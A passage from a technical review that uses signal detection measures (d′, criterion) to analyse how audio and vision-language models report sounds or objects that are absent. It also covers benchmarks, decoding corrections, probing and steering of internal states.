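*HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a range of newer models on 5,720 questions about speech, environmental sounds and music. Annotators checked every question in three rounds. Besides accuracy, the benchmark reports the share of "yes" answers, the accuracy of the yes/no answers, and the share of wrong answers that are unrelated to the question. It also reports a false refusal rate, or how often a model declines questions that can be answered from the recording.

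A model's share of "yes" answers means little unless we also know what share of the correct answers were "yes". On questions about which of two musical sounds came first, GPT-4o-Audio answered "yes" almost every time and scored 99.7%, so nearly all the correct answers must have been "yes".

Two sets of questions about environmental sounds allow a rough estimate of d′. The first has 260 questions about sounds labeled as present in the clip, and the second has 257 about randomly chosen sounds that don't match the clip. If the correct answer is always "yes" in the first set, as the question template implies, accuracy on that set is the hit rate (H), and the error rate on the second is the false-alarm rate (FA).

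| Model | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.88 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Step-Audio-2 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 2.7 | −1.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 0.72 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.4 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.0 | −1.5 |

Step-Audio-2 and Kimi-Audio both answer "yes" too readily, but only Step-Audio-2 would benefit from a stricter threshold. Kimi-Audio gives the same share of "yes" answers whether or not the sound is present, so changing its threshold on the same evidence would probably shift its hit and false-alarm rates equally. Step-Audio-2 reports absent sounds about eight times as often as MiMo-Audio, although it seems to distinguish present from absent sounds at least as well.

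Zhao and colleagues list Qwen2.5-Omni among the models that say "yes" too often, especially on ordering and counting, but it is conservative on these presence questions. Its bias apparently depends on the type of question, so a single figure for the whole benchmark would hide the difference.

Refusals count as errors in both sets, which lowers H and raises FA for models that refuse a lot. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused so often that its d′ would be meaningless. In one published example, it replied that it had no access to audio files, so the recording may never have reached it.

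### Questions that take the sound for granted

Models also accept false premises about sounds. In *Audio Hallucination Attacks*, Seth, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared direct questions about absent sounds with questions that assume the sounds are present. The table shows how often each model treated the absent sound as present. "Plausible" sounds are ones that would fit the scene.

| Model | Random, asked directly | Random, presupposed | Plausible, asked directly | Plausible, presupposed |
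|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11% | 60% | 22% | 71% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2% | 87% | 16% | 89% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 23% | 76% | 21% | 86% |
| GPT-4 Audio | 24% | 84% | 64% | 91% |

Both kinds of question use the same recordings and the same absent sounds. Gemini 3 Pro rejects 89% of these sounds when asked directly whether they are present, but accepts 60% of them when the question presupposes them. Its errors on the presupposing questions therefore can't be mainly a failure to register what is in the recording. Those questions never ask for a "yes" or "no", so the model has to consider whether the sound is present without being asked.

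The direct-question figures are false-alarm rates reported without hit rates. Audio Flamingo 3's rate was only 2%, but this may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no", since it confirmed only 27% of the sounds that were present on HalluAudio. Seth and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on pairs of better and worse answers, which cut its acceptance of presupposed random sounds from 69% to 39%. They included questions about real sounds to keep the model from learning to deny everything, but reported no hit rate to confirm that this worked. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its errors on direct questions but raised them on presupposing ones, from 69% to 83% for random sounds.

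*MISHAP-Bench* (Soi, Segalini and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent models on 12,000 open-ended questions. Half of the questions contain a false premise about the clip, and the other half ask for related facts that the clip can't supply. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an unsupported answer to 36.5% of all the questions. That figure is not a false-alarm rate for sounds, because it includes the factual questions and because the scoring accepts an admission of uncertainty, so a model that always answered "I can't tell" would score 0% on this measure.

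### Words written for silence

A speech recogniser must make a yes/no decision about whether a recording contains speech before it transcribes anything. Word error rate, the standard measure of its accuracy, does not capture this decision well. It is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined for a recording without speech.

HalluAudio includes 192 recordings without intelligible speech, each with a question about what the speaker says. Ten of the eleven models got fewer than 9% of these right, and Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal got none. For one such recording, six models made up a sentence. MiMo-Audio's was "Thank you for watching!" and Phi-4-Multimodal's was "and subscribe for more videos!", which sound like the ends of online videos. The exception, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.9%. Its answer to the published example was that it had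 no access to the recording, so its score may reflect a tendency to refuse.

These are general audio-language models, and the question presupposes a speaker, so a dedicated speech recogniser might do better or worse on silence. Kuan and colleagues tested one such recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, on 489 noisy recordings of real conversation. About 24% of its transcripts contained at least one noun that nobody had said. That figure includes misheard words, so the share of transcripts with wholly invented nouns is at most about 24%. All the recordings contained speech, so the test did not measure how Whisper handles silence.

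To measure d′ for this decision, an evaluator would need recordings with and without speech at matched noise levels, much like Moseley and colleagues' bursts. A filter that removes doubtful passages would reduce false alarms, but it would probably also remove quiet speakers' words from the transcript.

### Sounds inferred from the picture

When a model receives video with sound, the picture can suggest a sound that the recording lacks. Nishimura, Nakada and Kondo (2024), in *On the Audio Hallucinations in Large Audio-Video Language Models*, asked one early model, Video-LLaMA-7B, "What do you hear?" about 1,000 videos. Human annotators found 332 of the answers to be hallucinated according to the paper's abstract, or 323 according to its body.

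Nishimura and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's reliance on the picture, but their evidence is thin. The most common error was to get the action right and the object wrong, for example reporting a trumpet when a tuba was playing, and a model that processed the audio well could also make that mistake. In another example, the model reported a crying baby although no baby appeared in the video. The researchers did not vary the picture and the sound separately.

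The recordings contained enough information to identify most of the errors. The team fine-tuned a separate model, which compares sound with text, on 400 of the labelled answers. Without the video, it detected 91% of the hallucinated answers, and about 85% of the answers it flagged were hallucinated.

More recent work describes the same behaviour. *Exploring Audio Hallucination in Egocentric Video Understanding* (2026) gives a case from first-person video in which a model reports the sound of digging based on the picture, even though it also receives the audio. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) describes a clip of a skateboarder crashing onto concrete, for which a model may report a heavy thud even if the sound is missing or out of sync with the picture. Such a clip could be used to test a model by keeping the picture the same and asking whether a thud can be heard. Answering "yes" is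 a hit if the thud is left in and a false alarm if it has been removed.

Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026), in *Don't Let the Video Speak*, use a similar manipulation for training. They swap the soundtrack and penalise the model if its answer stays the same. They also penalise descriptions of the picture presented as descriptions of the sound. The first penalty is better suited to improving discrimination, because a model that only reported fewer sounds would still give the same answer to both soundtracks and be penalised.

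### Audio-aware decoding

Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, changed how the model picks its words, without retraining it. Similar methods exist for images. At each step the model runs twice, once with the recording and once with a silent clip of the same length, and the method combines the two sets of logits. For a yes/no answer, the margins combine in the same way:

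new margin = (1 + α) × margin with recording − α × margin with silence

The setting α controls the strength of the correction. The correction can change an answer from "yes" to "no" only if the margin was larger with silence than with the recording.

Suppose the wording of a question adds an amount b to both margins and the recording adds E. The new margin is then (1 + α)E + b, so the wording counts for less relative to the sound. Because b differs from question to question, this could improve discrimination as well as move the threshold. (Silence may itself be evidence of absence, like the gray image used to estimate the language prior.)

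Hsu and colleagues report accuracy and the share of "yes" answers for Qwen2-Audio on the random foils, and the other figures are calculated from these two. The prompts in all five rows include an instruction to focus on the audio.

| α | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
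| 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The first increase in α lowers the false-alarm rate by 23 percentage points and the hit rate by about half a point, so discrimination improves. After that, d′ hardly changes and hits fall along with false alarms, so a higher α mostly acts as a stricter threshold. On Clotho-AQA, a general set of questions about recordings, raising α from 0 to 1 cut the false-alarm rate from about 0.40 to 0.13 and the hit rate from about 0.88 to 0.77.

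For other models, some of the improvement comes from the instruction. With SALMONN-7B, the instruction reduced the false-alarm rate from 0.87 to 0.60 with almost no loss of hits, raising d′ from about 1.0 to 1.7. Adding audio-aware decoding at α = 1 lowered the false-alarm rate further to 0.37, but it also lowered the hit rate from 0.98 to 0.92, so d′ stayed nearly the same, at about 1.8.

On the adversarial foils, Qwen2-Audio's F1 rose from 0.28 to 0.44 as α went from 0 to 1, while its accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.0%. Hits fell from 0.73 to 0.50 and false alarms from 0.79 to 0.58. Both before and after the correction, the model was slightly more likely to say "yes" when the sound was absent than when it was present. F1 improved only because it rewards "no" answers, which the model gave more often. Accuracy below chance suggests a problem with the data or the scoring. The hit rate at α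 = 1 is also 0.50 here but 0.86 with random foils, although Kuan and colleagues designed the versions to share the same questions about present sounds.

### Detecting unsupported sounds

In *From Attention to Semantics*, Sun, Lv and colleagues (2026) check a model's finished description of an audio clip for invented sounds. A language model uses attention to weigh earlier tokens as it produces the next one. They found that the model gave the audio similar total attention when naming real and invented sounds, but often attended to different moments. Their detector takes the moments the model attended to most when it named a sound and, for each one, finds the text whose internal representation most resembles the model's representation of the audio. If too few of these texts mention the sound, the detector flags it as invented.

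On AudioSet Strong, a set of labelled clips, the detector flagged 66% of the sounds Audio Flamingo 3 invented (hits) and about 6% of the real sounds it reported (false alarms). The figures were 62% and 19% for Qwen2.5-Omni, and 73% and 30% for Step-Audio 2 mini. These results are probably optimistic because, according to the paper's appendix, the test clips were selected after the outcomes had been inspected.

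To correct a description, the method silences the moments behind each flagged sound and has the model describe the clip again. In a first attempt, this removed a goat the model had invented from the description, but also some running water that was real. The final version protects the moments that support the sounds it accepts. The table compares it with ordinary and audio-aware decoding on AudioSet Strong and on DCASE2019, a set of domestic recordings. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of reported sounds that were unsupported, and the second is the percentage of real sounds described.

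| Model | Clips | Ordinary | Audio-aware | Silencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | AudioSet | 22.7 / 31.8 | 20.6 / 34.2 | 14.9 / 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | AudioSet | 30.5 / 35.5 | 28.9 / 38.4 | 21.4 / 38.6 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | AudioSet | 19.7 / 30.5 | 20.6 / 29.1 | 19.4 / 27.8 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | DCASE | 2.9 / 60.1 | 2.5 / 62.3 | 2.2 / 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | DCASE | 7.9 / 59.7 | 7.5 / 55.6 | 6.5 / 54.7 |
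| Step-Audio 2 mini | DCASE | 7.3 / 60.5 | 6.4 / 58.5 | 6.4 / 58.3 |

Silencing reduced unsupported sounds in all six settings. Coverage of real sounds rose in three settings and fell in the other three, and audio-aware decoding raised and lowered it in the same settings. On AudioSet, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni reported about a third fewer unsupported sounds and more of the real ones. On the domestic recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni lost 5 points of coverage while unsupported sounds fell by 1.4 points. A stricter threshold alone might have produced the same result.

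## Missing evidence, unused evidence and a wrong threshold

When a model often reports chairs in kitchens that have none, d′ and c show whether its answers poorly separate kitchens with chairs from those without, or whether its threshold for reporting a chair is too low. A low d′ can mean that the model's internal state contains no evidence that the chair is missing, or that it contains this evidence but the readout makes little use of it. A better image encoder would help only in the first case.

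A researcher can tell these cases apart with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate present from absent cases. The researcher compares the AUROC of the probe's scores with that of the model's yes/no margin on the same pictures. The hit and false-alarm rates show where the threshold lies.

| Fault | Probe's AUROC | Margin's AUROC | Hit and false-alarm rates |
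|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | About equal to each other |
| Unused evidence | High | Clearly lower | Depend on the threshold |
| Wrong threshold | High | About as high | Both too high or both too low |

A model can have more than one of these faults at once.

The margin can do worse than the probe because it measures the internal state along a single fixed direction. In most models, the logit of a word is the product of the final state h and a vector w for that word, so the margin is (w_yes − w_no)·h. Suppose the states for present and absent cases have means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. Discrimination along a direction w is then

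d′(w) = w·(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(wᵀΣw)

A linear probe is trained to find the direction that separates the two groups most. The model's own direction has to work for every yes-or-no question, so the groups may overlap more along it. If they are two standard deviations apart along the best direction but only one apart along the model's, the AUROC is 0.92 for the probe and 0.76 for the margin. Moving the threshold can't close this gap, because it only changes where the cut falls along the model's direction.

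In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) found a gap of this kind on six vision tasks. The models often answered at chance, but probes at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder alone.

### Photographs with a missing part

*MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can detect that part of an object is missing. From 175 photographs, the researchers made 452 edited copies, each with one essential part removed, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They showed each model the original and the edited copy separately and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The first two answers both count as "yes", which is a hit on an original and a false alarm on an edited copy.

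Nine models released in 2026 answered 94–100% of the originals correctly but detected the absence in only 40–70% of the edited pictures. Three people who did not know which pictures were edited detected it 98% of the time and made no errors on the originals. Their score is somewhat inflated, because the researchers re-edited any item that at least two of the three got wrong.

The last two columns below follow from the published rates.

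| Model | H | FA | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.971 | 0.299 | 83.6% | 2.4 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 0.965 | 0.396 | 78.4% | 2.1 | −0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.985 | 0.458 | 76.3% | 2.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.998 | 0.531 | 73.3% | 2.8 | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.942 | 0.500 | 72.1% | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 0.978 | 0.538 | 72.0% | 1.9 | −1.1 |
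| GPT-6 Luna | 0.991 | 0.573 | 70.9% | 2.2 | −1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.965 | 0.549 | 70.8% | 1.7 | −1.0 |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 0.962 | 0.604 | 67.9% | 1.5 | −1.0 |

All nine models have liberal thresholds. GPT-6.1 Sol has the highest d′, even though Gemini 3.8 Flash's balanced accuracy is ten points higher. If these figures were exact, GPT-6.1 Sol would mainly need a stricter threshold. But it missed only one of the 452 originals, and two more misses would have lowered its d′ to 2.4, level with Gemini's. The figures also depend on the assumption that the evidence is equally spread in present and absent cases, which is doubtful here. All nine models failed on 73 of the edited pictures and all nine succeeded on 72, so the absent cases vary a lot in difficulty.

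A second experiment gives the opposite ranking. Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, without naming the part in question. Gemini listed that part for 86% of the originals and 20% of the edited copies, which gives a d′ of about 1.9. GPT-6.1 Sol listed it for 89% and 37%, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. These rates are far enough from 0 and 1 to give steadier estimates, though a model may leave out a part it has detected. The two experiments therefore don't establish which model ranks higher.

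The three answer options also work as a crude confidence scale. If only "clearly visible" counted as "yes", Claude Sonnet 5.5's false-alarm rate would fall from 46% to 24%, but MiMo v2.6 Pro's would fall only from 60% to 57%. This stricter threshold would therefore do little for MiMo. Its value for Claude depends on how many originals Claude rates as hard to see.

The researchers also gave the models a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part. Giving this report after the model's first answer raised the share of absences noticed by 6–30 percentage points, but 44–85% of the initial errors remained. Because the models received the report only for edited pictures, where it was true, the experiment can't show whether they used the evidence better or just became less likely to say that a part was present.

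### Evidence of absence or traces of editing

To find out where the errors arise, Luo and colleagues examined a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It answered correctly for 97% of the originals but detected only 29% of the absences. They trained a linear probe at each layer to separate edited pictures from originals, using the state of the last token before the answer. No photograph contributed pictures to both the training and test data. From the second layer on, the probe's AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.94. The model's probability of "not visible", when it had to answer without reasoning first, had an AUROC of 0.82.

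By the tests above, the model has both unused evidence and a threshold that is too liberal. Luo and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the model's internal state while it runs. Their vector pointed from the average state for originals to the average state for edited pictures. On 179 pairs not used to compute the vector, steering at layer 27 raised balanced accuracy from 62.6% to 71.7%. The rates at each steering strength are below, with d′ and c calculated from them.

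| Steering strength | H | FA | Balanced accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.721 | 62.6% | 1.3 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 0.944 | 0.631 | 65.6% | 1.3 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 0.922 | 0.542 | 69.0% | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| 8 | 0.782 | 0.348 | 71.7% | 1.2 | −0.2 |

Discrimination hardly changed, so steering seems to have made the threshold stricter. Balanced accuracy rose because the original threshold was so far from the midpoint. A new prompt that told the model to be a careful visual inspector and to think step by step had a similar effect, cutting false alarms from 71% to 54% and hits from 97% to 93%, again with a d′ of about 1.3. Neither result shows that the model began to use evidence it had not been using.

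The gap between 0.82 and about 0.92 is better evidence of that kind, but it depends on what the probe detects. Luo and colleagues trained it to separate edited pictures from originals, and editing leaves traces that the probe could detect instead of the missing part. A generative editor made 64% of the edits, and human annotators rated the edited pictures as looking more manipulated (2.8 against 1.4 on a five-point scale). The probe already reaches 0.87 after the first layer, before the language model has had much chance to relate the named part to the picture. Luo and colleagues also trained probes on the visual tokens from two regions of each picture. The AUROC was 0.734 for a region far from the missing part and 0.727 for the region where the part should have been, which is hard to explain if the probes were detecting the absence.

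They acknowledge that the signal may reflect traces of the editing rather than the part's absence. A fairer comparison would use control pictures that the same editor had altered elsewhere, leaving the part in place.

### False alarms about excavators

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, avoids much of this problem by editing both pictures in each pair. The study is about construction workers at risk of being hit by an excavator. Zhou removed all the workers from a photograph of a building site, then pasted one back in, either close to the excavator or well away from it. After manual checks, 355 pairs remained. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, had to answer "HAZARD" or "SAFE".

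Qwen answered "HAZARD" for 85% of the near pictures and 74% of the far ones, and InternVL did so for all of both. Zhou considered three explanations: the models might not recognise the worker or the excavator, might not represent the distance between the two, or might represent the distance but give it too little weight.

Probes on Qwen detected workers and excavators almost perfectly in a separate set of photographs. When asked directly, Qwen confirmed the pasted worker in only 62% of the pictures. This doesn't explain the false alarms, because overlooking a worker should make Qwen answer "SAFE". The distance probe had to generalise to scenes absent from its training data.

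| Model | AUROC of distance probe | AUROC of answer score | False alarms on far pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.82 | 0.68 | 74% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.91 | 0.63 | 100% |

InternVL shows why all three measurements are necessary. Its answers alone suggest that it can't tell the pictures apart at all, but its answer score ranks near pictures above far ones somewhat better than chance, and its internal state separates them well.

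Zhou describes the score behind each answer as

S = b + Δr + ε

where S is the log-odds of "HAZARD" and r is 1 for a near worker and 0 for a far one. The offset b is the average score of the far pictures, Δ is the average increase when the worker moves close, and ε is the remaining variation. The model answers "HAZARD" when S is above zero, so it gets a far picture right only if b + ε is negative.

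For Qwen, b was 0.68 and Δ was 0.62. For InternVL, b was 8.03 and Δ was only 1.03, which is why it classified no far picture as safe. The absent distribution is centred on b and the present one on b + Δ. If the distributions have equal spreads and both kinds of error are equally bad, the ideal threshold is halfway between the centres, at about 1.0 for Qwen and 8.5 for InternVL. Both models instead use a threshold of zero.

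Most of Qwen's offset came from having a worker and an excavator in the same picture. With the worker removed, Qwen answered "HAZARD" for only 11% of the scenes. Adding a far worker raised its score by 1.48, which was 2.4 times the increase from then moving the worker close. Even in the quarter of far pictures with the greatest distances, Qwen raised a false alarm 66% of the time. InternVL answered "HAZARD" even without a worker, so the excavator and the question were enough to produce that answer.

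The offset b explains the false alarms, but it shifts every score equally and so doesn't affect AUROC. Qwen's answer score has a lower AUROC than its probe (0.68 against 0.82) because Δ is small compared with ε, and moving the threshold can't change that.

### Why using the distance beat moving the threshold

Some of Zhou's attempts to correct Qwen only exchanged hits for correct rejections. Switching off eight attention heads, components that pass information between tokens, raised specificity (the share of far pictures correctly called safe) by 15 percentage points. But it also lowered the hit rate by 10 points, and a stricter threshold would have done just as well.

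The successful method steered the model only when the distance probe put the probability that a worker was near below 25%. At the strongest setting, its hit rate was 0.78 and its specificity was 0.58. A threshold with the same hit rate had a specificity of only 0.36, so the method raised d′ from about 0.4 to 0.9. Applying the same steering to every picture gave roughly the same results as a stricter threshold.

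The reason follows from the formula. Suppose steering subtracts k from the score of each picture it acts on, and the probe triggers it for a share g_far of the far pictures and g_near of the near ones. The average gap between near and far pictures then becomes

new Δ = Δ + k(g_far − g_near)

A stricter threshold is equivalent to subtracting k from every picture, so both shares are 1 and the gap doesn't change. The probe triggers steering more often for far pictures, which widens the gap.

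This is good evidence that Qwen's state contained information that its answers underused, at least on these pictures. It is weaker evidence that the model could correct itself, since the researcher supplied the probe and the labels used to train it. Reading the answers directly from the probe would have given a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 68% after steering. InternVL's answers did not change, because the steering was too weak to overcome its offset.

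The result also doesn't hold for ordinary photographs. Zhou tested Qwen on 70 unedited pictures in which a worker stood within an excavator's operating radius and 70 in which every worker stood outside it. Qwen's hit rate was 93% and its false-alarm rate was 89%. The AUROC was 0.56 for its answer score and 0.52 for the distance probe. The probe may have relied on features peculiar to the pasted pictures. For example, the far workers probably stood closer to the edge of the frame. Alternatively, the model may represent distance less well in crowded scenes, in which case better visual processing would help. Zhou concludes that it probably wouldn't, but the results on natural photographs don't rule this out.

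### Neurons that respond to absent objects

Some of the evidence of absence is in individual neurons. In *Unveiling the Response of Large Vision-Language Models to Visually Absent Tokens*, Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a dog lying in a meadow and a dog lying on a bed. They asked LLaVA-1.5 about both possibilities for each picture. They then scored each neuron by how little the distribution of its activations on words that matched the picture overlapped with the distribution on words that didn't.

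They then changed the activity of 900 high-scoring neurons, about 0.25% of the neurons in the relevant part of the network. They also trained a linear classifier on neurons of this kind and used its output as the answer.

| Condition | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.952 | 0.520 | 1.6 | −0.9 |
| Neurons set to zero | 0.960 | 0.585 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Neurons doubled | 0.952 | 0.495 | 1.7 | −0.8 |
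| Classifier decides | 0.895 | 0.225 | 2.0 | −0.2 |

The classifier more than halved the false alarms, so in at least 57% of the cases where the model had wrongly answered "yes", the neurons carried enough information for the classifier to answer "no". Doubling the neurons' activity reduced false alarms by only 2.5 percentage points. Kim and colleagues conclude that the neurons play a key role in recognising absence. The interventions show that the neurons have some influence on the answer, since changing randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, but the classifier made much more use of the information in them than the model did.

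One weakness is that the researchers chose the neurons using only questions the model had answered correctly, which could favour neurons that reflect the answer the model is about to give as well as the picture. The classifier also succeeded on questions the model got wrong, which suggests that this bias doesn't fully explain its success.

The classifier also worked on POPE, which it had not been trained on. On the adversarial split, LLaVA-1.5's false-alarm rate fell from 31% to 9% and its hit rate from 91% to 78%, so d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.2. Much of the fall in false alarms came from a stricter threshold, since Jayakumar and Thilak, using a different setup, had measured a false-alarm rate of 12% for the unmodified model at the same 78% hit rate. For the newer Qwen2-VL, d′ stayed at about 2.3 and accuracy fell from 86.8% to 85.5%.

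### How many errors involve unused evidence

In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) estimate how common such errors are. They asked two models about the colour, material or shape of objects in over 6,000 photographs. Their probe converts the state of each visual token into a ranking of the model's vocabulary. If the photograph shows a red car, for example, the probe checks whether "red" ranks above the other colours at the tokens covering the car. Visual tokens come before the question in the sequence and can't draw on it, so this evidence can't come from the question's wording.

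The probe found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. Because a probe can detect evidence that isn't there, the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let u be the true share of errors with evidence, m the share in which the probe finds none, and n the probability that it finds none when there really is none. Errors without evidence contribute (1 − u)n to m, so

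(1 − u)n ≤ m, and therefore u ≥ 1 − m/n

Nobody can measure n directly, so Veikherman and colleagues add noise to the object and use the share of errors in which the probe then finds nothing. For LLaVA, m is 15.6% and n is about 69%, which gives a lower bound of 77.5%; the bound for Qwen is 61.0%. Both bounds rest on the assumption that the probe finds nothing at least as often when evidence is truly missing as when noise partly obscures it.

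As a further test, they made the models attend more to the object in question. This corrected 25% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but three quarters of the supposedly fixable errors remained. More attention may also be the wrong remedy for some of them, because *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that the deeper layers of such models attend more to the relevant part of the picture than to the rest even when the answer is wrong.

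These percentages concern the attributes of objects that are in the picture, so they don't measure how often a model that invents a whole object has evidence that the object is absent but doesn't use it.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe shows that information is available to a classifier trained to find it. The model may never use that information, or the probe may have found something else that goes along with the right answer. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another. When the answer was "above" or "below", the model was right 59% of the time, but a probe could decode the correct answer with 94% accuracy. Steering along a related direction raised the model's accuracy to 79%. This gain alone does not establish that steering unlocked unused visual evidence, though that is the obvious interpretation.

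The researchers then replaced every picture with a plain gray one. The model's accuracy was 60%, and steering raised it by 19 percentage points, almost as much as the 21 points with the real pictures. The model wasn't using the picture for these questions, with or without steering. On questions about left and right, accuracy dropped from 82% to 49% with the gray pictures, so the test can detect when the model does use the picture.

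Liao and colleagues attribute the probe's success to the model's habit of answering "above", but a constant habit couldn't reveal which answer is right. Even with the gray picture, the model's average accuracy over the two answers was 70%, so the questions must contain clues, perhaps because lamps tend to be above tables. The probe could be using these clues or visual evidence that the model doesn't use. Running the probe on gray pictures would help to settle this.

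For front and back, the model was right 31% of the time with the picture and 45% without it. It uses the visual evidence, but in the wrong direction. A margin with this fault would have an AUROC below 0.5, and neither a stricter threshold nor a better encoder would be the natural fix. The researchers found a similar pattern in most of the 14 models they tested.

Swapping internal states between two runs gives more direct evidence of whether a model uses visual information. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on edited pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs. The model usually gave the familiar count, which for the ostrich is two. In about half of these errors, a probe at some middle layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. They then ran the model on the normal picture and replaced the last token's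 state at one layer with the state from the edited picture. This had little effect on the margin between the two counts in the middle layers, but it moved the margin by 0.22 at layer 27 of 36 and by 0.30, the full effect of the extra leg, at the output.

The small effect in the middle layers doesn't prove that the evidence there is unused, because the swap leaves the visual tokens of the normal picture in place and later layers can retrieve the two legs from them again. The swap does show which states of the last token influence the answer, which a probe alone can't. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), for example, a probe is perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although the causal influence is concentrated around one early layer.

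Degrading the picture is a simpler check, but the results are hard to interpret when the question asks whether an object is present. Zhou, Zhang and Wang blurred the pictures in RePOPE, the relabelled version of POPE, until no outlines remained. About half of the answers never changed, and more than 90% of those were correct. Some of the unchanged answers may be guesses from the question. But "no" is also a reasonable answer about an absent object when the picture shows only a blur, so an unchanged "no" doesn't indicate that the model ignored the original picture.

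Even when a probe has found the right information, it can be difficult to get the model to act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a text-only task in which a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, yet the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. Two steering methods were tried. One changed nothing. The other corrected 19 of the misses but turned 4 of the 65 correct detections into misses, raising the hit rate from 45% to 56%. To tell whether the model discriminated better or only lowered its threshold, one also needs to know how many harmless cases it began to flag.

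## What sets the threshold, and whether it moves alone

If discrimination and threshold are separate properties, we should be able to change one without the other. Telling an observer to avoid false alarms, paying more for hits, or announcing that most cases are positive should each change c but not d′, because none of these changes the evidence. This works fairly well in people. In *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias*, participants had an average c of −0.13 when the instructions stressed finding the target and 0.73 when they stressed avoiding false alarms, with similar d′. Every participant's c moved in the intended direction, but the size of the shift ranged from 0.23 to 1.54.

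Three studies from 2026 test the premise on text-only language models, so they are only indirect evidence about models that process pictures and sound.

### Temperature

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. The softmax function first divides every logit z by the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At a low temperature T, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a high T it picks less probable ones more often. The logits stay the same, so raising T looks like changing a threshold while the evidence stays fixed. For *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli preregistered the prediction that T would act this way.

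Two versions of Llama-3-8B (with and without instruction tuning) and an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as "signal" and incorrect ones as "noise". The evidence was the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, so discrimination here means how well that average separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli predicted that the criterion, c, would move while AUROC stayed constant to within about 0.016.

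The table shows results for the larger of the two question sets, at the lowest and highest temperatures.

| Model | AUROC | d_a | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned | 0.74 → 0.81 | 1.43 → 1.50 | −2.85 → −2.07 |
| Mistral, instruction-tuned | 0.62 → 0.76 | 1.86 → 2.15 | −2.88 → −2.56 |
| Llama-3, base | 0.75 → 0.86 | 1.03 → 1.57 | −2.51 → −1.43 |

Raising the temperature increased AUROC by 0.07–0.15 across both question sets and also moved the criterion, c, so temperature does not change the threshold alone. The increase in AUROC does not mean the models had more knowledge at high temperatures, as the base model's accuracy on one of the sets fell from 59% to 34%.

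The analogy between temperature and instructions to a listener fails because temperature changes the answer being judged. A listener hears the same recording whether or not the instructions call for caution, but a language model may write a different answer at a higher temperature. Some of these answers contain improbable words, which are usually wrong, so the errors are probably easier to tell from the correct answers.

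A one-word answer of "yes" or "no" leaves less room for this, but temperature would not work as a threshold there either. The probability of "yes" rather than "no" is 1/(1 + exp(−margin/T)). If the model always outputs the more probable word, T has no effect, since dividing the margin by T does not change its sign. If the model samples, T adds randomness that pulls H and FA towards 0.5. For the kitchens with average margins of +3 and +1, sampling at T = 1 would cut d′ from 2 to about 1.

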